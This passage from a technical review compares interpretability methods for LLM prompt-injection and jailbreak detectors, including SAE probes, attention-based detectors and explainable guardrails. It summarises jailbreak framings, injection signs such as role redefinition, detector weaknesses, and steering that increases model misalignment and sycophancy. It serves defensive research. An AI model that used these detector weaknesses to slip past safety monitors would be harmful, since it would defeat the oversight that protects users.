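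2. For each answer, calculate the gradient g, which shows how small changes in the prompt's activations would change the model's loss. A high loss means that the answer is improbable.
3. Estimate each feature's effect on the answer with the formula below.
4. Average the estimates over the prompt's tokens, subtract the acceptable answer's result from the bad answer's, and average over many pairs.

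effect of feature i ≈ −(g·d_i) × ((a − a_mean)·d_i)

Here a is the activation vector, a_mean is its average over many prompts, and d_i is the feature's direction. The formula has the same form as w_j (z_j − baseline_j), with a slope in place of the coefficient. A positive result means the feature made the answer more likely. The exact alternative is to replace one feature at a time with its average and rerun the model each time, but their SAEs typically have two million features.

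Researchers compared the 100 features with the largest attribution differences with 100 chosen more simply, by how much their activations differed between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. To check both lists, they steered the models with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

In the first case, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers to study a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had also begun to misbehave more broadly. In the second, they used 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature, which the researchers call "provocative", came first on both attribution lists. Steering with it increased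 misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second.

These results don't contradict the weak correlations in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested explanations of a probe against the language model's behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead calculated their attributions from the language model's own answers, averaged over dozens of pairs, and looked for the strongest features, which is easier than ranking every feature correctly for one sentence.

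A security team could use signed contributions and latent attribution together. If a jailbreak got past the safety classifier and the language model answered it, signed contributions would explain why the classifier missed it, and latent attribution could suggest why the model complied. The features behind the two explanations may be quite different. The team would still need to test the second explanation by steering the model, because the latent attribution formula assumes a constant slope and can fail if the slope changes between the average and the actual activation.

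### Scores from attention

In a language model, each attention head combines information from earlier tokens, and its attention weights show how much it takes from each. These weights are never negative and add up to 1. They show which tokens a head used, but not whether their information raised or lowered a score.

Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector, uses attention weights directly. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), it first uses 30 normal sentences and 30 synthetic injections to find heads whose attention is easily diverted. Its score is one minus the average share of attention these heads give the trusted instruction, so a high score means that attention has moved toward untrusted material. The detector needs the attention weights, which optimised software doesn't return, so the engineer has to use a more basic version of the attention calculation.

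*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) criticizes this average for treating every head equally and replaces it with a linear classifier that learns a weight for each head. Each head's signed contribution is its weight times its focus on the instruction, and everything about linear classifiers in this comparison applies to this method.

In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) propose a score for each attention head in a fine-tuned text classifier. The score combines the head's effect on the classifier's logits with its share of the information passing through the network. They applied it to a DeBERTa model trained to detect prompt injections and found different patterns in correct and incorrect verdicts. However, heads rarely have labels that an analyst can understand, so the score is more useful for locating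 an error in the network than for describing its cause.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) divides a detector's score among the tokens of the prompt. The detector projects each head's output onto a refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations on harmful and benign instructions. It subtracts the benign average of this projection, divides by the benign standard deviation, and averages the results for the heads with the highest values. The detector classifies a prompt as harmful if this average exceeds a threshold.

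A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so the score can be divided exactly:

token's contribution = attention × (token's projection − benign average) / benign standard deviation

In this made-up example with one head, the benign average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1:

| Token | Attention | Projection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "story" | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| "explosives" | 0.3 | 0.9 | +2.1 |
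| "please" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | +1.6 |

"Story" gets the most attention but lowers the score. An explanation based on attention alone would put it first.

Yin and colleagues demonstrate the method on a prompt that uses a fantasy setting to request a copyrighted film script. Words such as "script" and the film's title raised the score in all three models they tried, while the words that set the scene had mixed signs. They chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often the method gives a sensible result.

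The split is exact only for the heads that the detector selected. Deleting a token can change which heads have the highest values, so the score may change by more or less than that token's contribution. A token's vector also contains information from the words before it. If "please" follows "explosives", some of the contribution assigned to "please" may come from "explosives".

With Llama 3 8B, the detector did about as well as WildGuard, a trained safety classifier, across ten datasets (average F1 of 0.888 versus 0.880). However, the detector flagged about 58% of a set of difficult harmless prompts. The signed token contributions could help explain those false positives, although Yin and colleagues don't use them for that.

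### Highlighted words and written reasons

A classifier can also learn to produce an explanation along with its label. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a fine-tuned text classifier that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the label.

To create training examples, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each prompt: why it was safe, and why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it accepted the correct premise and rejected the wrong one, which is a sensible filter against a model that agrees with whatever the question assumes. They kept the words that appeared in both answers.

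On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, LEG's highlighted words had an F1 score of 79.6, compared with 45.9 for SHAP and 31.7 for LIME. These scores measure how well each method matches GPT-4o-mini's labels of the important words. Islam and Surdeanu had trained LEG to reproduce such labels, but they applied SHAP and LIME to a separate classifier that had not been trained on them. If a classifier flags a prompt because of an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation should highlight that word, which would lower its F1 score.

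A separate test of faithfulness masked the words that LEG had marked as unsafe with the most confidence. The F1 score of LEG's verdicts on AEGIS2.0 fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked and to 37.8 with three. The highlighted words clearly affect the verdict, but masking them may also remove the harmful request, in which case "safe" could be the right answer for the remaining text. Masking the same number of random words would show how much of the drop comes from damage to the prompt alone.

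LEG's highlights don't have sizes that add up to the score. The verdict and the highlights come from separate outputs of a shared network, so they can disagree on a particular prompt. The highlights are quick to produce and easy to read, so they are useful for a first look at a flagged prompt.

Written reasons are further from the classifier's calculation than signed contributions are. A judge model can explain that a prompt uses a story as cover to ask for illegal instructions, and a reviewer can compare this explanation with the company's rules. Islam and Surdeanu object that GuardReasoner, a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning, offers no guarantee that the reasoning is faithful and needs up to 78 GB of graphics memory. The first objection is their judgement rather than a test result. A reviewer can test a written reason by removing the cue it mentions and running the judge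 again. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge didn't need that cue to reach it.

### Which method to use

| Question | Method | Baseline | Cost for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features produced a linear classifier's score? | Signed contributions | Activation of zero | One run of the language model |
| Why does this prompt score higher than usual, including any missing evidence? | SHAP for a linear classifier | Average activation on chosen prompts | One run, once the averages are known |
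| Which features produced a nonlinear classifier's score? | SHAP or integrated gradients | Chosen by the engineer | Many evaluations of the classifier |
| Roughly how does the score depend on each feature near this prompt? | Gradient times input | Chosen by the engineer | One gradient calculation |
| What would the score be without this feature? | Deletion | Zero or the average | One recalculation per feature |
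| Which words raised or lowered the score? | LIME or Kernel SHAP | The prompt without the word | Often 1,000 runs or more |
| Which tokens raised an attention-head detector's score? | Token decomposition | Average on benign prompts | One run that returns attention weights |
| Which features made the language model give this answer? | Latent attribution, then steering | Average activation | One gradient calculation per answer, plus the steering runs |
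| Which words would justify the verdict to a reader? | Highlighted words, as in LEG | None | One run of the guardrail |
| What reason can a reviewer compare with the rules? | A written reason | None | Generating the text |

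## What is lost by using a classifier built on interpretable features?

A classifier built on SAE features usually catches fewer attacks than a probe on raw activations. The gap depends on the language model and the test data, and in one published comparison the SAE classifier was more accurate.

### Accuracy on unseen datasets

Fomin compared the two kinds of classifier on datasets that had been left out of their training:

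| Language model | Measure | Raw probe | SAE classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Every prompt has equal weight in the accuracy figures, so the largest datasets have the most influence. On Llama 3.1 8B, BIPIA alone accounts for about 72% of the raw probe's 7.3-point lead over the SAE classifier. The raw probe labelled 63.1% of BIPIA prompts correctly and the SAE classifier 26.1%. Without BIPIA, the lead would shrink to about 2.4 points. The SAE classifier was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets.

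The other large losses were also on attacks. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 58.4% on LLMail's email injections, from 79.4% to 65.2% on Mosscap's password extraction and from 55.8% to 41.9% on a set of multilingual jailbreaks. It rose from 82.6% to 85.7% on Enron's ordinary emails. A company mainly worried about hidden instructions in emails would therefore see a much larger drop in accuracy than the average.

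The choice of layer doesn't explain the gap, since Fomin's raw probe did no worse at the SAE's layer than at layer 31.

Gemma's result in favour of SAE features may be partly due to the threshold used for the raw probe. Fomin reports an AUC of 0.920 for Gemma, apparently for the raw probe, which is hard to reconcile with that probe's accuracy of only 68.3%. Let J be the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of attacks caught and the share of benign prompts flagged. The AUC can't exceed 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so an AUC of 0.920 requires a J of at least 0.6. At the threshold that gives this gap, the share of attacks caught and the share of benign prompts passed would average at least 80%. If the AUC does belong to the raw probe, the probe ranked prompts well but its threshold was badly placed.

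On Llama 3.3 70B, the SAE classifier and a raw probe at the same layer performed almost equally well on average but very differently on particular attacks. The SAE classifier caught every InjecAgent attack, while the raw probe caught 28.7%. An engineer choosing between them would have to test both on the attacks that matter to the company.

### A score worse than chance

Rahman's 2026 preprint, *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, reaches a more negative conclusion. Its benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four language models. The raw probe had the higher AUC on every model. The gap was 0.05 on Llama 3.3 70B, more than 0.2 on two small Gemma models and 0.39 on Llama 3.1 8B.

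On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE probe's AUC was 0.477, so a benign prompt scored higher than a malicious one slightly more than half the time. This can happen when a pattern in the training data reverses in the test data or when the experiment has a mistake, and Rahman's project page doesn't give the cause. Fomin's SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.838 on the same language model, so the 0.477 is poor evidence about SAE features in general. Fomin's accuracy figures on Gemma 3 27B also contradict Rahman's statement that SAE probes always lose.

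Rahman's explanation for the losses is more persuasive. SAE training penalizes reconstruction error, and losing a direction along which activations hardly vary adds little error, even if that direction separates attacks from benign prompts. Suppose 99% of the variation in some activations reflects topic and 1% reflects whether the text tries to give the model an order. An SAE that captured only the topic would have a reconstruction error of 1%, but a classifier built on its features couldn't detect the order.

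Rahman looked for the lost information in the directions that carry safety information. One direction accounted for 13% of the variance in the rebuilt activations but 58% of the variance in the part that the SAE failed to rebuild. A classifier given both the raw activations and the SAE features recovered 88–106% of the raw probe's performance, so the SAE features added little.

### The dispute of 2025

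Researchers already disagreed in 2025 about whether SAE features help with classification. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, reported F1 scores above 0.8 on safety-related tasks, better than classifiers that used the model's hidden states or word counts. Fomin reached a similar score on jailbreak data with ordinary cross-validation, but the score was about 8 points lower on unseen datasets.

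In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions where an SAE ought to help, such as having few training examples or many wrong labels. The SAEs didn't seem to help even then. Fomin summarises the study as covering 113 tasks, with SAE probes doing worse in 98% of settings. The researchers' own summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says only that SAE probes don't consistently beat the alternatives in difficult conditions.

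Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to the work of a safety classifier. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts and tested them on prompts from a different distribution. The SAE probes did worse than linear probes trained on raw activations, which the team found to be very effective and to need little compute. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

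This is a company's informal account of its own work, which the team didn't think suited to a paper. But the team had invested in SAEs, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their failure. The two negative results are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, presents a case for the other side in its 2025 account of using SAE probes to detect personal information for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. According to Fomin, it compares activation probes with a language model used as a judge, on proprietary data, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. If the probes beat the judge, that would also show only that activations are useful, which critics of SAEs accept, not that the SAE is necessary.

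The evidence has since become more mixed. Besides Fomin's result on Gemma, Assogba and colleagues found, in tests on four models and thirteen jailbreak attacks, that steering with SAE features balanced safety and usefulness as well as or better than defences that change raw activations. But steering a model away from a harmful answer is a different task from detecting an attack, so this doesn't overturn the negative results on classification.

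### Other readable features and other measures

It is also hard to replace a less transparent classifier with readable features other than SAE features. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) built a score from recognisable signs of injection: attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, imitate a system prompt, redefine the model's role or evade detection. It compared this score with word-based, meaning-based and fine-tuned text classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data.

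The fine-tuned text classifiers did best overall. Adding the readable score to them gave modest gains in some settings, including better detection at low false positive rates in harder settings. A simple word-based classifier was still competitive on harmless prompts designed to look like injections. Readable features were therefore more useful as an addition to a strong classifier than as a substitute for one.

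Most comparisons of raw and SAE probes rely on AUC, which averages over all false positive rates, including rates no company would accept. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found detectors with high AUCs that missed most attacks of a particular type at a low false positive rate. They also set the threshold of a raw probe on Llama 2 to flag 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, but it flagged 19.8% of prompts from real users. A raw probe with a higher AUC than an SAE probe could therefore still be the worse choice in a live system. A fair comparison would measure both at the same false positive rate on real traffic.

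### Detectors that use SAE features directly

Some researchers have built the whole detector from SAE features, so that the explanation and the verdict come from the same calculation.

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) replaced the weighted sum with rules, in a system since renamed ConceptGuard. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the first attention layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,500 harmful prompts. They kept 134 "rich" features after discarding 7,719 that were hardly ever active and 339 that mainly responded to punctuation, common words or stock phrases. One of the 339 responded to the word "here" in a sentence they had added to the start of every prompt.

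A rich feature counts as active if it rises far enough above its average. The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight rich features are active on the same token. Aswal and Hudelot tested their rules on 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones written by GPT-4.1:

| Detector | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Ten activations anywhere in the prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
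| Any one feature | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| All 134 features | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0% |

The best rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard 3 1B, but its false positive rate would make it unusable on its own. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. The table may also overstate the rules' performance, because Aswal and Hudelot tried many settings and reported the best, apparently judging them on the same test prompts.

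The explanations are also limited, because an analyst could name the eight features that triggered the rule and still not know what kind of harm it had detected. All 134 rich features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded to "illegal and dangerous activities".

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use a sum much closer to signed contributions. Their detector reads an answer token by token while a language model writes it, and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. It needs no labels for individual tokens, only prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe as a whole. For each SAE feature, Fang and colleagues take the highest activation in each labelled text and calculate:

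s_j = (average on unsafe texts − average on safe texts) / (standard deviation on unsafe texts + standard deviation on safe texts)

These classifiers typically use the 32 features with the highest s_j. A token's score is the sum of each feature's activation times its s_j, so s_j is the feature's coefficient. If a feature averages 3 on unsafe texts and 1 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, its s_j is 1.0. An activation of 2.4 then contributes +2.4 to the token's score.

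Keeping only the highest values of s_j selects features that push toward unsafe, so the detector has the same strengths and weaknesses as a monotonic classifier. The formula also sets each coefficient separately, so when two features detect almost the same thing, both get full weight and the detector counts the same evidence twice. Logistic regression would account for their overlap.

Fang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3Guard-8B, a fine-tuned safety classifier, and compared F1 scores:

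| Test set | Qwen3Guard-8B | NExT-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, average of three sets | 84.4 | 90.8 |
| Answers, SafeRLHF | 63.2 | 88.8 |
| Answers, BeaverTails | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Answers, Aegis2.0 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Answers, average | 77.7 | 84.3 |

NExT-Guard's higher average on answers comes entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two sets, it did slightly worse than the classifier whose activations it reads. One possible reason for the gain on SafeRLHF is that SafeRLHF and Qwen3Guard use different standards of harm, and the labelled texts used to compute s_j were closer to SafeRLHF's.

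These results show that a short sum of SAE features can compete with large fine-tuned classifiers. They don't show that the SAE is responsible for this performance, because the comparison leaves out a probe on the same raw activations. Moving the SAE from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by about 20 points, which suggests that layer 9, where ConceptGuard first placed it, was a poor place to look for harm.

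### Letting one classifier decide and another explain

A company can avoid the loss of accuracy by using a raw probe for the verdict and SAE features only for the explanation. Zenity's system and Rahman's InterpGuard both work this way. InterpGuard's raw probe had an AUC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets left out of training. For each flagged prompt, InterpGuard lists the most active SAE features and looks up their names.

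Rahman reports that 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active features. This doesn't show that those concepts caused the classifier's verdict. A harmless question about why two cleaning products are dangerous together would probably activate safety-related features too, so the figure means little without the corresponding percentage for benign prompts.

The explanation may describe a different classifier from the one that decided. In this made-up example, a raw probe flags a question about a school worksheet:

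| Feature | Activation | Contribution in the SAE classifier | Contribution to the raw probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous chemicals" | 6.0 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| "School homework phrasing" | 4.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| "Asks for instructions" | 1.0 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| Everything else | | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Logit | | −0.7 | +1.8 |

A list of the most active features would put "dangerous chemicals" first, although it hardly affected either classifier. The SAE classifier would have let the question through, mainly because of the homework phrasing. The raw probe flagged it because of "asks for instructions", the least active feature listed. Only the final column, which comes from the decoder method, shows why the probe flagged the question.

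Fomin's accuracy figures show that such disagreements are common on unfamiliar data. On BIPIA, the two accuracies are 37 points apart, so the classifiers disagreed on at least 37% of the prompts. Among the prompts that the raw probe labelled correctly, the SAE classifier gave the opposite verdict on at least 58%. The classifiers' overall accuracies across all the datasets imply disagreement on at least nearly 10% of prompts. The true figure could be much higher, because prompts that only the SAE classifier labelled correctly offset those that only the raw probe did. In a live system, classifiers trained on all the datasets should disagree less often on familiar prompts, but a new kind of attack would be unfamiliar.

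When the SAE classifier and the raw probe reach different verdicts, the engineer should withhold the SAE classifier's explanation or mark it as unsupported. Even when they agree, the explanation may not apply to the raw probe, because two classifiers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Important cases still need an edit-and-rescore test on the raw probe.

### When a feature's name is wrong

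Even exact contributions can mislead if the features have the wrong names. The names usually come from the strongest activations, but most activations in real traffic are weaker. Suppose an analyst reads examples at three levels of activation for a feature called "explosives":

| Activation | Share of examples about explosives |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 95% |
| 4 to 6 | 60% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 10% |

In a hypothetical case, a feature's name is accurate for the examples that activate it most strongly but wrong for nine in ten of those that activate it most weakly. The risk of such errors is real for Fomin's roleplay jailbreak, because six of the ten listed features had activations of about 1 or less.

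The texts used to interpret features also limit the names those features can be given. Aswal and Hudelot categorised ConceptGuard's features from the harmful prompts that activated them, and their SAE was trained on no harmless prompts. A feature that responds to any mention of streets would get a category such as crime, because every mention of a street in the collection came from a harmful request. This may help explain why the rules blocked so many harmless prompts.

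The token position at which a classifier reads its features can also cause problems. Fang and colleagues ignore the chat template's markers because these often have extreme activations and SAEs are usually trained on random pieces of text rather than formatted conversations. Fomin's SAE classifier reads its features at one of these markers. This might be why the "non-English/encoding" feature was so active on an English jailbreak, although nobody has tested this explanation.

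A feature may also have a useful effect without representing the concept its users have in mind. A security team could name a feature "harmful request", for example, and be wrong about why their defence works. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated Assogba and colleagues' selection of 25 features for defending against jailbreaks, on a version of Llama 8B. Of these, 21 responded mainly to position and four to content. Steering with the 21 positional features made the model resist an unfamiliar jailbreak, while steering with the other four had little effect. This supports the earlier suspicion that the features with nearly identical averages responded to something simpler than harm.

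A better test of a feature's name is whether someone can use it to predict activations on new texts. The engineer gives a person only the name and 50 prompts, asks them to mark which prompts should activate the feature, and compares their answers with the real activations. The prompts should cover the whole range of activation and come from the company's own traffic. A report can then show the share of correct answers next to the feature's contribution, as a measure of confidence in the name.

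Checking 50 prompts for each of Fomin's 131,072 features would take more than 6.5 million judgements, but doing so for only the 50 features with the largest coefficients would take 2,500. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the cost of explaining features in detail prohibitively high. They add that safety concepts are rare in ordinary text, so it is hard to know which SAEs will have precise features for them.

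Testing features one at a time can also produce wrong names. Fomin cites Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), who found that inspecting single SAE features mislabels their causal role because pairs of features interact. For example, strengthening either of two features might leave a language model's answer unchanged, while strengthening both makes it refuse. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither affects refusal. These interactions don't change the signed contributions, because the classifier only adds its features up. They matter when someone names a feature after its effect on the language model and uses that name to explain the classifier.

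An adversary can also manipulate SAE features, so a list of harmless-sounding contributions doesn't prove that a prompt is safe.

### Can reviewers avoid reading private prompts?

Explanations might protect privacy by letting reviewers look at a list of features instead of a customer's message. No published study appears to have tested this, and Fomin leaves for future work even the question of whether people find the explanations useful.

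A list of feature contributions can't replace the message when a reviewer has to judge the sender's intent. Reviewers also need to read texts to check that the features are named accurately. They can use public or synthetic texts for some of this, but names that fit those texts may be wrong for the company's own traffic, which is where they matter.

The list can also reveal private information. If a message activates "pregnancy symptoms" and "employment dispute", a reviewer learns a lot about the sender without reading the message. Goodfire's work for Rakuten relied on activations containing signs of personal information. Anyone with the complete list of feature activations and the SAE's decoder can also approximately reconstruct the model's original activation vector. The company should therefore protect stored feature lists as carefully as the messages they came from.

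Explanations are more likely to reduce the number of messages people read. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 messages and reviewers use the contributions to sort them into 12 groups. They could then read ten from each group and 80 others at random, or 200 messages instead of all 1,000. The display could also hide features about health, religion and similar subjects unless they affected the verdict.

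A company could test the stronger claim by having one group of reviewers judge flagged messages from the contributions alone and another judge them from the full text. The test should include false positives with plausible contributions, because reviewers who can't see the message are most likely to approve a wrong verdict in those cases.
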